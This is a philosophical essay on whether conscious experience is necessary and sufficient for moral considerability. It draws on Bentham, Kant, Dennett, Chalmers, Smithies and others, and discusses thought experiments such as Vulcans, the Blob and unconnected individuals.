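# Is Conscious Experience Necessary and Sufficient for Moral Considerability? The Claim and the Evidence That Would Test It

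## Experience, agency and mattering for one's own sake

A newborn baby feels hunger, cold and pain but can plan almost nothing. A chess program searches through possible moves for the ones that lead to checkmate, and presumably feels nothing. Almost everyone thinks the baby matters morally for its own sake, but few people think the program does. If someone deleted it, only people who still wanted to use it would have grounds for complaint. Many philosophers trace the difference to the baby's capacity to feel, and some of them hold that this capacity is both necessary and sufficient for mattering morally for one's own sake. Others have focused on the capacity to reason and choose. Over the past two decades, psychologists have also studied which of these capacities ordinary people respond to when they decide whom to care about.

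A *phenomenal state* is a mental state that there is something it is like to be in, such as pain, joy or seeing red. Phelan and Waytz (2012), in *The Moral Cognition/Consciousness Connection*, concede that nobody has defined the notion satisfactorily and that many writers just point to examples, like a pang of hunger or the taste of pastrami. The word "conscious" also has uses that don't refer to feeling. A lobster that comes round from sedation regains consciousness in the sense that it responds to its surroundings again, but this doesn't settle whether lobsters feel pain. "Experience", below, always means phenomenal states.

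An *agential state* is a mental state or capacity that serves thought and action, such as a belief, an intention, a plan or self-control. The definition leaves open whether the state is felt, since some agential states may well be. Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, counts the experiences of thinking and acting as varieties of consciousness, alongside sensory experience and affective experience (pleasure, pain, happiness, sorrow). A person who agonises over a chess move may therefore be in a state that is both agential and felt. A chess program, if it has intentions at all, presumably has them without feeling anything.

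### What it is to matter

A being is *morally considerable* if it matters in moral decisions for its own sake. "Moral status", "moral standing" and "moral patienthood" are common terms for the same property in the literature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, an animal has this property if there is some moral reason to avoid its suffering for the animal's own sake, whatever the consequences for anyone else.

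The last clause separates considerability from usefulness. Someone who destroys a beautiful painting may wrong its owner and the people who would have enjoyed it, but does not wrong the painting. The bioethics chapter *Moral Status* uses this example and then turns to animals, where it is easier to lose track of who the victim is. Cruelty to a dog might wrong the dog, or only the people who are fond of it. The chapter tests this with a case in which someone beats a bird to death. Nobody owns the bird, and nobody will ever learn of the beating. If the act is still wrong, as the chapter holds it plainly is, then damaged property and offended onlookers cannot be what makes it wrong.

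The painting and the bird can both be damaged, but only the bird seems to be worse off for it. A being whose life can go better or worse for it is a *welfare subject*, and many philosophers think moral considerability depends on being one. Chalmers finds it plausible that a being matters because it is a welfare subject, and the bioethics chapter includes a being's interests in its analysis of moral status. But this doesn't settle which beings matter, because people also disagree about which beings are welfare subjects. Some believe that every living thing has interests, including trees, while others believe that only beings with feelings do.

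Considerability is also distinct from moral responsibility. A responsible being is open to praise and blame for what it does, whereas a morally considerable being gives others reasons to treat it in some ways and not in others. A newborn is morally considerable, but nobody can sensibly blame it for crying all night. The philosopher Daniel Dennett noticed that when we declare a man insane, we stop holding him accountable but still treat him as a person in most ways. Theriault and Young, in *Taking an "Intentional Stance" on Moral Psychology*, add that we would not excuse ourselves for behaving badly towards him. Responsibility without feeling is at least conceivable. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that a being could act, possess moral concepts and respond to moral reasons without being phenomenally conscious. Whether such a being would matter for its own sake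 is a further question. Most agency falls far short of moral responsibility. A cat stalking a bird, for example, pursues a goal with some skill, but nobody holds it morally responsible.

A being can be morally considerable without mattering as much as a human does. Chalmers calls a being's status full if it matters as much as ordinary humans do and in the same way, and partial if it matters to any extent at all. On the common view, dogs have partial status. The Stanford Encyclopedia article says that full status brings a very stringent presumption against killing or harming the being, even to save several others. On some accounts, it also brings strong reasons to aid the being and treat it fairly. A being could lack all of this and still be considerable if there were even a slight reason, for its own sake, not to hurt it.

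Choices between two beings are an unreliable guide to their moral status. Someone who would rescue a human before a rabbit may consider their status equal but think the human has more to lose by dying.

### Bentham and Kant

In 1789 Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, asked what could justify abandoning a feeling creature to a tormentor. In the passage reprinted as *A Utilitarian View*, he dismissed the number of a creature's legs and the hairiness of its skin, then considered reason and speech. A grown horse or dog, he observed, reasons and communicates far better than a human infant of a day, a week or even a month. Anyone who excludes the horse because it cannot reason must therefore exclude the infant too. According to 1000-Word Philosophy's *Can They Suffer?* (2022), Bentham also held that reason and language are irrelevant to whether one may cause pain: even if infants did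 out-think horses, the question would still be "Can they suffer?" Peter Singer renewed the argument in the 1970s and made explicit a step that Bentham had left implicit. In *Animal Liberation* (1975), he argued that a being which can neither suffer nor enjoy anything has no interests, so there is nothing of its own for anyone to take into account. In his later *Practical Ethics*, quoted in Godfrey-Smith's *Boundaries of Consideration* (2023), Singer called sentience "the only defensible boundary of concern for the interests of others". He used "sentience" as shorthand for the capacity to suffer or to enjoy, but other writers use it for any experience, including experience that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

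Immanuel Kant, writing at almost the same time, rested moral standing on reason. On his account, autonomy commands respect. Autonomy is the capacity to set ends for oneself through practical reasoning, and a being without it may be used merely as a means to others' ends. Garthoff, in *Meriting Concern and Meriting Respect*, includes among the capacities that Kant's theory requires the ability to represent reasons *as* reasons and to think of oneself as existing over long periods. A chess program does not evaluate whether checkmate is worth pursuing, so a Kantian can exclude it without mentioning feelings. The theory explains well why it is wrong to coerce or deceive people, but it accounts poorly for newborns, who have none of the required capacities. Some philosophers reply that the capacity to *develop* rational powers is enough, which includes infants but also early fetuses, and still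 excludes people with severe and permanent cognitive impairments. Kant did oppose cruelty to animals, though not for the animals' own sake, but because people who practise it may come to mistreat human beings.

The two traditions now overlap. Christine Korsgaard, a contemporary Kantian, argues in *Fellow Creatures* (2018) that humans have obligations to every animal with pleasant or painful experiences. In Godfrey-Smith's reading, she still officially treats agency as what matters, but counts only the agency of sentient beings. However, Bentham and Kant may have been describing separate ways of mattering. Mogensen's *Once More Without Feeling* starts from the idea that people merit both concern and respect. Concern naturally relates to how someone's life is going, and respect to their standing as someone who makes choices. If these are separate, a being may merit one without the other.

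### Two ways of seeing a mind

The question became empirical through a theory about prediction. Dennett distinguished three "stances" a person can take to predict what a thing will do. Someone taking the physical stance applies their knowledge of physics, for example to a billiard ball rolling towards another. Someone taking the design stance relies on what the thing is for, and can expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time without knowing how it works. Someone taking the *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and goals, and expects it to do whatever would best serve those goals.

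Dennett's example was a chess computer. A novice cannot calculate what the circuits will do or follow the program, so they have to predict its moves by asking what a sensible opponent would play. This method is useful whether or not the machine really thinks.

The method can also mislead, as Theriault and Young show with the 1997 match between Garry Kasparov and IBM's Deep Blue. Kasparov had earlier exploited the machine's reliance on an archive of tournament games in the opening by playing openings that were rare in tournaments. Near the end of the first game in 1997, a bug caused the computer to make a random rook move that Kasparov couldn't explain from what he knew of its design. Theriault and Young say this arguably pushed him to look for an intention behind the move, and he went on to accuse IBM of letting a grandmaster play for the machine.

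None of this makes anyone care about the computer. Theriault and Young remark that a bored player could take it apart and turn it into a toaster without a qualm. Dennett's list leaves out part of how people regard one another, and in 2006 the philosopher Philip Robbins and the cognitive scientist Anthony Jack proposed adding the *phenomenal stance*, in which one regards a thing as a subject of feeling. Gough (2024) explains in *Phenomenal consciousness and moral status* that, for Robbins and Jack, taking this stance requires a felt appreciation of what another's pain is like, beyond noting that the pain exists. This appreciation comes from an involuntary, bodily kind of empathy, which makes another's distress distressing to watch and another's pleasure usually pleasant. Robbins and Jack held that this capacity is separate from the one behind the intentional stance, and they tied moral concern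 to it. In support they pointed to psychopathy, where people seem to understand the feelings of others without sharing them, and to autism, where the reverse may hold, although Theriault and Young call the claim about autism controversial.

If empathy is part of the phenomenal stance by definition, we learn little from finding that people who take the stance care. It would be more informative to learn whether simply *believing* that a being feels, with no empathy assumed, leads people to treat it as mattering. Critics have also doubted that the feelings involved are phenomenal states in the philosophers' sense. Gough raises this doubt briefly, and Wyrwa (2025) presses it in *The bad and the good about the phenomenal stance*, objecting that defenders of the stance often conflate phenomenal states with emotions.

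In 2012 the *Review of Philosophy and Psychology* published a special issue on the link between consciousness and moral thinking, introduced by Phelan and Waytz. The contributors disagreed. Jack and Robbins argued that seeing feeling in something leads to moral concern for it, and that moral concern also leads people to see feeling. Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein proposed that every moral judgment involves two minds, one that intends and one that suffers. Sytsma and Machery (2012), in *The Two Sources of Moral Standing*, held that people treat experience and agency as independent cues to moral standing. Phelan and Waytz mentioned pollution as an awkward case for anyone who ties all moral concern to feeling, because it seems wrong primarily for harming an environment that feels nothing.

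### What people judge and what is so

Research of this kind examines *attributed experience* and *attributed agency*, the phenomenal and agential states that people believe a being has, whether or not it has them. It measures the concern people show for the being, whether or not the being merits any. The claim that experience is what makes a being matter can therefore be given a *descriptive reading*, as a claim about what people's moral judgments depend on, or a *normative reading*, as a claim about what in fact makes a being matter.

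A child who sees someone hit a toy robot and hears it whimper may believe that it is hurt and beg the others to stop, even if the robot contains only a switch and a loudspeaker. The child's reaction fits the descriptive claim, but it does not make the toy a possible victim. If an animal feels pain that no one has ever suspected, the descriptive claim predicts that people will be indifferent to it, while the normative claim implies that the animal still matters.

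Evidence therefore bears differently on the two readings. If experimenters found that people regularly care, for its own sake, about something they firmly believe has no feelings, that would count against the descriptive claim. A defender of the normative claim could answer that those people are mistaken, as people have been before. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia article, societies have routinely denied equal moral status, or any at all, to foreigners, racial minorities, women and disabled people. A careful survey in such a society would have accurately recorded mistaken judgments.

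Godfrey-Smith describes a 2022 experiment in which bumblebees were more willing to use a painfully hot feeder when its sugar solution was richer than that in the unheated feeders. Many researchers take this kind of trade-off as a sign of felt pain. The finding may help to show that bees feel, but it cannot test the normative claim that feeling is what makes a being matter. Someone who already accepts that claim will use the finding to apply it to bees.

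Philosophers mostly test the normative claim by argument and by imagining beings that have one capacity but not the other, but their verdicts on these cases are themselves human judgments. Sytsma and Machery suggest that the traditions of Bentham and Kant grew out of the two cues that they hypothesize guide ordinary people's judgments. If so, a philosopher who appeals to intuitions about a newborn or a horse relies on the same habits of mind that psychologists are trying to measure.

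## From association to necessity and sufficiency

"Moral concern goes with feeling" could describe a loose tendency or a rule without exceptions, and evidence for the tendency doesn't establish the rule. To distinguish such claims, let E mean that a being can have experiences, A that it has agency, and M that it is morally considerable. If beings can matter to different degrees, m is how much the being matters. R is everything else about it, such as its species or age. These letters stand for facts about the being on the normative reading, but on the descriptive reading E and A stand for what people believe about it, and M and m for the concern they show.

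1. *Association.* Beings that feel are more likely to matter than beings that don't: P(M | E) > P(M | not E), where P is a proportion and the upright bar means "among those with".
2. *Causal contribution.* For at least some beings, adding experience and changing nothing else makes them matter more: m(E, A, R) > m(not E, A, R) for some A and R.
3. *Sufficiency.* Every being that feels matters, whatever its agency: E → M.
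4. *Necessity.* No being matters unless it feels: M → E.
5. *The strong thesis.* A being matters if and only if it feels: M ↔ E.
6. *No contribution.* Two beings that have the same experiences and differ only in agency matter equally: m(e, A, R) = m(e, not A, R) for every e and R. The small e stands for everything the being can feel, which may be nothing.

A single being can refute sufficiency or necessity, and refuting either one refutes the strong thesis. Sufficiency is false if a snail feels but doesn't matter for its own sake, and necessity is false if a redwood matters for its own sake but feels nothing. The no-contribution claim compares two beings, so a counterexample needs a pair, such as two animals that feel exactly the same things, where only one can plan and that one matters more.

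No single case can refute association, just as one long-lived smoker doesn't refute the link between smoking and early death. Nor can one case refute causal contribution, because that claim requires only that experience makes a difference somewhere. One pair of cases that differ only in experience could prove it, but refuting it would require showing that experience makes no difference against any background. The word "causal" fits the descriptive reading best, since convincing people that lobsters feel pain may cause them to care about lobsters. On the normative reading, "contributes" means only that the capacity for pain is part of why a lobster matters, not that pain causes it to matter the way a flame causes water to boil.

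The strong thesis combines sufficiency and necessity, so it implies a perfect association between feeling and mattering in any population that includes both beings that feel and beings that don't. Neither claim implies an association by itself. If everything mattered, sufficiency would be true, but feeling beings would be no more likely to matter than gravel. If nothing mattered, necessity would be true only because there could be no counterexample. Conversely, even a very strong association doesn't imply either sufficiency or necessity.

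### A correlation of 0.8

Take 100 kinds of being, half of which feel.

| | Matters | Does not matter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feels | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Does not feel | 5 | 45 | 50 |

Among the kinds of being that feel, 90% matter, compared with 10% of those that don't. The correlation for a table like this is the product of the two agreeing cells minus the product of the two disagreeing cells, divided by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals (each 50 here). The result is (45 × 45 − 5 × 5) / 2,500 = 0.8, which is very high by the standards of psychology. But feeling is neither sufficient nor necessary for mattering in this table, because five kinds feel but don't matter and five others matter but don't feel.

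The table's four counts could be the same even if the strong thesis were true. All 50 kinds that matter might be able to feel, and none of the others, but whoever compiled the table might have misjudged one kind in ten. Five kinds that can feel would then be recorded as unable to, and five that can't would be recorded as able to.

Now suppose that only agency makes a being matter. The 45 kinds that feel and matter can also plan, as can the five that matter without feeling, but no other kind can. The kinds that matter are then exactly those that can plan, and giving a being experience would not make it matter more. The correlation of 0.8 arises only because feeling and planning usually occur together. So the association doesn't entail that experience even contributes causally to mattering. Adding more kinds in the same proportions would not help decide between these possibilities. That would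 require examining the ten apparent exceptions closely and comparing beings that differ in experience but have the same agency.

### Mattering at all and mattering more

Agency can make a difference even when the strong thesis has no exceptions. For example, people might rate how much moral concern four beings deserve from 1 (none) to 7 (the most possible), with 4 as the threshold for counting at all.

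| | No agency | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| No experience | 1 | 1 |
| Experience | 5 | 6.5 |

Both beings that feel are above the line and both that don't are below it, so the strong thesis holds. Agency still raises the score of a being that feels from 5 to 6.5. If considerability is all-or-nothing, both scores mean only that the being matters, so experience alone determines considerability and the strong thesis implies the no-contribution claim. If considerability comes in degrees, the strong thesis settles only which beings have some of it, and agency may help determine how much.

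Lee (2025), in *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*, compares welfare to weight. An object has weight only if gravity acts on it, but how much it weighs also depends on its mass. Likewise, perhaps only conscious beings can be doing well or badly, but how well they are doing depends partly on things like knowledge or satisfied desires, which an unconscious being might also have.

The extra 1.5 points refute the no-contribution claim only if the two feeling beings feel the same things, and it is not enough that both feel something. An animal that can plan may also be able to dread next week, and dread is a further experience. Shepherd observes in *Non-human moral status* that cognition could raise a being's status indirectly, by making its experience richer, even if only experience counts.

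The strong thesis is thus compatible with two positions, which Shepherd lists separately. The first is that consciousness is necessary and sufficient for some moral status, but other things can raise that status further. A bonobo might outrank a snail partly because it can acquire knowledge and form caring relationships, and not only because its stream of consciousness is richer. The second is that only experience contributes to moral status. It is the one that satisfies the no-contribution claim, and people may reach it from the theory that things can make a life better or worse only by affecting experience.

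On a view that Chalmers finds "at least somewhat attractive", consciousness of any kind is necessary and sufficient for partial moral status, and conscious thought is necessary and sufficient for full status. The view is easy to misclassify because thinking raises a being's status, but only conscious thinking does this. Two beings with the same experiences would therefore have the same status, so the view is consistent with the no-contribution claim.

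In the table of ratings, any line between 1 and 5 gives the same result. With the line at 6, only the being with both capacities would count, and experience would no longer be sufficient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts a being as having moral status if it matters to any degree, so the line belongs just above 1. If the being with agency alone had a rating of 2, the strong thesis would still pass with the line at 4, but it would fail with the line just above 1, which matches what most philosophers mean by moral status.

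Philosophers disagree about whether moral status comes in degrees. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia article called the term "moral considerability" extremely ambiguous and noted that some writers use it for a status that comes in degrees. The current version contrasts two conceptions. On a *threshold* conception, every being with the relevant capacity has the same status, however well it can exercise the capacity. On a *scalar* conception, a being can have higher status if it has more of the capacity or a second morally relevant one. For example, the capacity for consciousness might give a being less status than the capacity for preferences, while both together give slightly more than preferences alone.

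A scalar view has the awkward consequence that, if intelligence were the ground of status, cleverer people would have a stronger right not to be killed. A threshold view, also awkwardly, puts a wide moral gap between a being that barely has the required capacity and one that just falls short. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* notes that sentience and most other proposed grounds come in degrees, so anyone who draws a line must justify both the choice of property and how much of it is enough. Godfrey-Smith thinks sentience probably has no sharp lower boundary and is willing to let considerability fade along with it, so that beings that are more clearly sentient would have interests more worthy of consideration. This principle concerns how much beings matter, which the strong thesis alone does not settle.

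The no-contribution claim can be true even if the strong thesis is false, because moral considerability may depend on some third factor. Suppose that only being human mattered. A woman in an irreversible coma would matter and a dog would not, so experience would be neither necessary nor sufficient. Agency would make no difference either, since a dog that could make plans would still not be human. An experiment that found no effect of agency would therefore leave both the necessity and the sufficiency of experience to be tested.

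### Coincidence and explanation

An "if and only if" claim also depends on which beings it covers. The strong thesis might be true of every being that has ever existed but not of every being that could exist. Suppose, to simplify, that all and only the beings with nervous systems can feel. Someone who thinks feeling is what counts and someone who thinks having a nervous system is what counts will then pick out the same beings, so no actual animal could show which of them is right. They would disagree, however, about an imagined creature that felt pain through a different kind of tissue.

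This is one reason philosophers discuss beings that nobody expects to meet, such as *zombies*, which are as much like humans as possible but feel nothing. A merely possible being can refute the strong thesis only if the thesis covers all possible beings. Someone who restricts the thesis to actual beings can ignore zombies, but the thesis is then much less interesting, because a pattern among actual beings could be an accident of how life evolved.

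Even a claim that is true of all possible beings may fail to identify what makes a being matter. If a being matters if and only if it feels, then it also matters if and only if it feels and seven is a prime number. The second claim holds whenever the first does, but the fact that seven is prime has nothing to do with why a being matters. Lee makes a similar point about necessity and sufficiency separately. Being made of atoms is necessary for being a welfare subject, but nobody thinks it is ethically significant. Being an exact duplicate of Lee is sufficient, but that isn't ethically significant either. Lee therefore further claims that consciousness *makes* something a welfare subject. Philosophers call this relation *grounding*. One fact grounds another if the second holds in virtue of the first.

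People who agree about which beings have moral status can disagree about why. Van der Deijl (2025), in *Sentientism and the Welfare Level View*, compares three explanations of why all and only conscious beings would have moral status. The first is that consciousness is valuable to whoever has it. The second is that it gives a being the capacity for welfare. The third, which van der Deijl believes, is that being conscious gives a being some *level* of welfare, even if that level is zero.

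Van der Deijl argues against the first explanation by imagining Peaks, a person whose wonderful and horrendous experiences exactly cancel out. Peaks's consciousness has no value to Peaks on balance, but Peaks surely matters. A defender of the explanation could reply that it's enough for some of a being's experiences to have been good or bad for it. Van der Deijl responds with Constanze, who was born with a condition that keeps the value of her experience at zero. If a treatment could give her pleasures like everyone else's, there would be a reason, for her sake, to provide it. The reply seems to fail for Constanze, at least for those who share this intuition. Van der Deijl accepts the strong thesis throughout and uses these cases only to test explanations of why it would be true.

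### Having a capacity and using it

In the strong thesis, E means that a being has the capacity to feel. A person in dreamless sleep feels nothing, but hardly anyone thinks they stop mattering morally while asleep. Lee distinguishes a version of the phenomenal theory that requires a conscious state from one that requires only the capacity for such a state. Lee has some sympathy with the first but calls it "quite radical", and defends the second. On the capacity version, a patient under general anaesthetic is not a counterexample to necessity. The same distinction applies to agency, since the patient isn't planning anything but will be able to again.

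Some philosophers also give weight to whether a being exercises a capacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia article attributes to Richard Arneson the view that if two beings have the same specific capacity but only one ever exercises it, that one has the higher moral status.

A capacity can also be immediate or remote. A silent English speaker has an immediate capacity to speak English, but can speak Mandarin only in the remote sense that they could learn it. Van der Deijl applies this distinction to the capacity for welfare. A frozen human embryo has this capacity in the remote sense, because it might develop into someone who enjoys things. If a remote capacity is enough for moral status, the embryo qualifies although it has never felt anything, which defeats the purpose of tying status to consciousness. If only an immediate capacity counts, people can lose their status through a temporary medical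 condition.

An intermediate view would count whatever a being can do because of its own constitution. Van der Deijl objects with the case of El, who has to stay awake during surgery. Doctors could give her a drug that temporarily blocks all pleasant and unpleasant feeling, or they could remove the brain centres that produce such feeling and return them unharmed afterwards. Her experience would be the same either way, so it would be odd if only the removal suspended her moral status.

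A similar problem arises for the capacity to have any experience at all, because both the sleeper and the embryo lack experience now and may have it later. Most defenders of the strong thesis want to include the sleeper and exclude the embryo, so they need to say how immediate the capacity must be. Van der Deijl relies on levels of welfare, but this doesn't obviously avoid the problem. Someone in dreamless sleep has no experience that could be good, bad or neutral for them, so their welfare level seems either to lapse during that sleep or to depend on a capacity.

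### Any experience, or only pleasant and unpleasant experience

"Sentientism" is a common name for the view that all and only sentient beings matter, but the name is ambiguous because "sentient" is. Chalmers therefore distinguishes two views. *Consciousness sentientism*, which is the same as the strong thesis, holds that a being has moral status if and only if it can have some kind of conscious experience. *Affective sentientism* holds that a being has moral status if and only if it can have pleasant or unpleasant experience.

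Shepherd notes that affective sentientists may say consciousness is necessary for moral status but not sufficient. On their view it is necessary because any being that can feel pleasure or pain is conscious, and it is not sufficient if there could be a being whose experiences were all neutral. Chalmers is sympathetic to consciousness sentientism and considers affective sentientism "near-obviously false". He agrees with its defenders that a capacity for pleasure or pain is enough for moral status but denies that it is necessary. His main counterexample is the *Vulcan*, an imagined being that consciously perceives, thinks and acts but never feels anything pleasant or unpleasant.

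*Non-necessitarianism* is the view that experience may be sufficient for moral considerability but is not necessary, because other features of a mind can also be enough. In *Consciousness Ain't All That*, Levy (2024) urges philosophers to take seriously a version on which considerability rests on functional properties, which concern what a being's states do rather than how they feel. Levy allows that phenomenal consciousness may be sufficient for moral value, but suggests that it may contribute relatively little to how much a being matters overall. Shepherd thinks that most philosophers and bioethicists writing on the subject take consciousness to be necessary, but argues that their grounds are not secure enough to guide policy on non-human beings.

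The two kinds of sentientism may agree about nearly every animal. Chalmers thinks affect is among the most primitive kinds of consciousness in evolutionary terms, so all or most conscious animals probably have it. He expects the difference to matter more for artificial systems, because researchers have a better idea of how to build perception and thought than anything like pleasure or pain.

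## Is having any experience enough to matter morally?

If a dog has caught its paw in a trap, its pain gives anyone who could open the trap a reason to do so for the dog's own sake. Moral considerability requires nothing more than such a reason, so a being that can suffer is the easy case for sufficiency. Shepherd notes in *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies* (2024) that anyone who ties moral value to pleasure and pain can point to the experiences themselves, since what is good or bad about them is how they feel. Lee reports that nearly everyone accepts that being a welfare subject is enough for moral status, and quotes Roger Crisp as saying that a theory on which welfare didn't matter "would be given no credence at all". Kant is an exception where animals are concerned.

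The strong thesis goes much further and implies that any experience is enough, even if it is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and even if the being that has it can't want, plan or remember anything. The trapped dog is poor evidence for this, because it also wants to get free and may remember the trap next week. Philosophers have therefore imagined beings that lack some of these capacities.

### Pain without memory or desire

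In *Suffering and Moral Status*, McMahan (2021) describes creatures that feel pleasure and pain but have no memories, desires, intentions, hopes or fears. He calls them *unconnected individuals* because nothing in their minds links them to their own past or future. Some simple animals may be like this, though the argument requires only that such creatures could exist.

An unconnected individual that is having pleasant experiences could go on having them, or it could vanish just as an exact copy appeared and had the same experiences instead. McMahan thinks it makes no difference which happens, and concludes that the individual doesn't matter in itself. But he also thinks it matters whether the individual is in pain. While it suffers, there is a moral reason to stop the suffering for the individual's own sake, whereas there is never a reason to do anything for the sake of a plant. McMahan therefore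 says that unconnected individuals have moral *standing* but not moral *status*, though most writers use the two terms interchangeably.

These creatures are morally considerable by the ordinary definition, since there is a reason to spare them pain for their own sake. So experience seems to be enough even without agency, as long as it includes pain. But McMahan thinks an unconnected individual is little more than a place where suffering occurs, so "for its own sake" adds almost nothing to the claim that there is a reason to end a bad state of consciousness. A person, by contrast, might want to live even though she knows the rest of her life will contain more bad than good, and killing her would wrong her even if death did her no harm. McMahan finds nothing in an unconnected individual that would call for this kind of respect.

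Still, replaceability seems to show only that the creature's survival doesn't matter. The creature could have a claim not to be hurt without having a claim to go on living. Shelly Kagan, as McMahan describes his view, treats moral status as a number by which to multiply a being's gains and losses in welfare. If the number is 1 for a person and 0.5 for some animal, a harm of 10 counts as 10 for the person and 5 for the animal. If the number were zero, even agony would count for nothing. So on this view, if an unconnected individual's pain counts at all, that individual must have at least a little moral status.

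One could also doubt that such creatures could suffer. Some philosophers analyse pleasure in terms of desire, and if an unpleasant sensation is simply one that its subject wants to be rid of, a creature without desires could not have one. Smithies, in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, says that pleasure is arguably more basic than desire. If so, primitive creatures might fare well or badly without wanting anything.

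### Thought and purpose without pleasure or pain

Chalmers's Vulcans think and act consciously but feel nothing pleasant or unpleasant. They are named after the species in *Star Trek*, though Mr Spock has some emotions and so doesn't fit the description. No human is known to fit it either. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who is insensitive to pain and has little or no experience of fear, anxiety or sadness, fits only about half of it, because she has plenty of positive experiences. A Vulcan would never eat good food for enjoyment, but it might still devote its life to science or to helping the people around it because it judged these things important.

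Chalmers asks whether, if you can't save both, you should save one ordinary human or five Vulcans. He thinks it would be wrong to kill the Vulcans. He also thinks it would be monstrous to kill one Vulcan to save yourself an hour's drive. He judges that a Vulcan's life matters roughly as much as a human's, although in a choice between one Vulcan and one human, it might matter whether the human could look forward to joy or to suffering.

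To support these verdicts, Chalmers imagines people whose feelings are only very slightly pleasant or unpleasant. If they matter about as much as anyone else, then someone who thinks Vulcans don't matter has to explain how a tiny difference in feeling can make a huge moral difference. If they matter only a fraction as much, this suggests that real people with a narrow emotional range matter less than people with a wider one, which Chalmers thinks is obviously false.

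Affective sentientists could reply that every threshold view, including consciousness sentientism, has the first of these problems. But the example still has some force. It's hard to believe that a person with a career, friends and opinions matters mainly because of a few barely noticeable twinges, and a Vulcan could have everything that person has except the twinges.

Smithies suspects that people who sympathise with Vulcans haven't imagined them properly. A Vulcan lacks more than bodily pleasure. In an example he adapts from Fred Feldman, an injured motorcyclist has taken an anaesthetic so strong that he feels no sensations, yet he is pleased to have survived. A Vulcan could not be pleased about that or anything else. Smithies thinks it also could not feel amused, angry or afraid, or long for anything, because all of these involve feeling pleased or displeased.

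Smithies also denies that the wrongness of killing a Vulcan would show that it has moral status. It would be monstrous to destroy a rainforest or a great work of art to make your commute easier, but he thinks neither has moral status and both matter only through their effects on beings that do. Chalmers responds by stipulating that the Vulcan's death affects nobody else, and still judges it about as bad as the death of a human. Smithies's comparison also fits the case of the hour's drive better than the choice between one human and five Vulcans. Few people would let someone die to save five paintings, so anyone who shares Chalmers's verdict on that choice probably isn't thinking of Vulcans as valuable objects.

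However, Chalmers thinks the Vulcans matter morally because they consciously think and act. If he is right, they are counterexamples to affective sentientism, but they don't show that every kind of experience is enough to matter morally.

### The Blob and the pure thinker

Smithies's counterexample to sufficiency is the Blob, an alien that looks like a blobfish and drifts along the ocean floor, unable to move itself. It has a meagre stream of sensations, perceptions and thoughts, so that on seeing something red it might think "That is red". But it doesn't care whether red things are there or whether it goes on existing. Smithies can't see what would make its life go better or worse, since giving it more red objects or taking them away would neither help nor harm it. He concludes that nothing we do to a Blob, even destroying it, could wrong it.

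Chalmers discusses a simpler blob that has only occasional experiences of brightness. He is "somewhat inclined" to grant it partial moral status, because any experience may acquaint a being with something and so give it some meaningful contact with the world. He admits that this intuition is much weaker than his intuition about Vulcans. Kagan, whom van der Deijl quotes, imagines a creature that occasionally experiences blue and experiences nothing else, and suspects that this may not be enough for it to matter morally.

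Chalmers is far more confident about *pure thinkers*. These beings have rich conscious thoughts about subjects like mathematics and philosophy, but no senses, no pleasant or unpleasant feelings and no motivation to act. He thinks killing one would be a wrong comparable to killing an ordinary human. Smithies's Blob also thinks, so the two philosophers seem to disagree about whether conscious thought is enough, though their examples of it are very different. A being working through a proof seems to have something to lose, even if it feels no satisfaction, but a being that occasionally registers a colour doesn't seem to.

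One reply to Smithies is that the Blob would lose its consciousness, and that consciousness is good for whoever has it. Charles Siewert imagines an operation that would remove all your experience but leave your behaviour unchanged. Many people would refuse it, apparently because they value experience for its own sake. Smithies would refuse it too, but he thinks this is because he would lose particular experiences, such as the pleasures of wine and philosophy. If an accident were going to leave him in a permanent coma, he wouldn't care whether he spent it unconscious or with a monotonous tune going round in his head.

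Smithies also argues that if being conscious were good for a creature whatever it experienced, this benefit would outweigh a sufficiently mild pain. A creature that felt only a dull ache for its whole existence would then be doing well overall, which he finds implausible. He allows that consciousness may still be valuable in some other way, as knowledge may be valuable even when it does the knower no good. A universe that contains a Blob might be more wonderful than one that contains only rocks, even if the Blob is no better off for being conscious.

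### Why would feeling be necessary?

Smithies asks why consciousness should be *necessary* for moral status, and argues that the best answer implies it isn't *sufficient*. He doesn't want to rely on verdicts about Blobs.

Smithies rejects the simple answer that only experiences can make a life better or worse. He cites Robert Nozick's thought experiment about an experience machine, which could give you the experience of having friends and achievements when you had neither. Many people think that a person with real friends is better off than someone in the machine, even if their experiences are identical. If they are right, welfare depends partly on things other than experience, and we would need to explain why a being that feels nothing couldn't have those things.

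Smithies's own explanation uses two concepts. An *intrinsic desire* is a desire for something for its own sake, not as a means to something else. A *justifying reason* makes an action sensible and doesn't merely explain why it happened.

1. All and only welfare subjects have moral status.
2. *The resonance constraint.* A being is a welfare subject only if it has intrinsic desires, or similar attitudes, that give it justifying reasons for action.
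3. *The hedonic constraint.* These attitudes give a being justifying reasons only by disposing it to feel pleasure or displeasure in what they are about.
4. Therefore, a being with no capacity for pleasure or displeasure has no moral status.

Smithies takes the first premise from Chalmers as common ground. The second develops an idea of Peter Railton's, who thought it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" if that good could leave the person indifferent even when they were rational and informed. Nothing is good or bad for a stone, because nothing matters *to* a stone, and Smithies thinks the same is true of a Blob. The constraint doesn't imply that whatever you desire is good for you. Someone who believes that friendship is an objective good can accept the constraint, provided they add that friendship isn't good for a person who is wholly indifferent to their friends.

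The constraint concerns reasons, not motives, because a being can apparently fare well or badly without being moved to act. Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers, for instance, have desires about the weather but no disposition to act on them. Their welfare may still depend on whether the sun seems to come out.

The third premise rests on Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who tries to turn on any radio that he sees is off. He doesn't want to hear music or the news, and he gets no pleasure from turning radios on or from imagining it. Smithies stipulates that Radioman acts intentionally, not by reflex, so he wouldn't press a switch if he believed it would set off a bomb. His disposition explains why he turns on a radio but doesn't seem to give him any reason to do so. Smithies holds that an intrinsic desire always provides some reason to act, even if other reasons outweigh it, and so infers that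 Radioman doesn't really desire to turn radios on.

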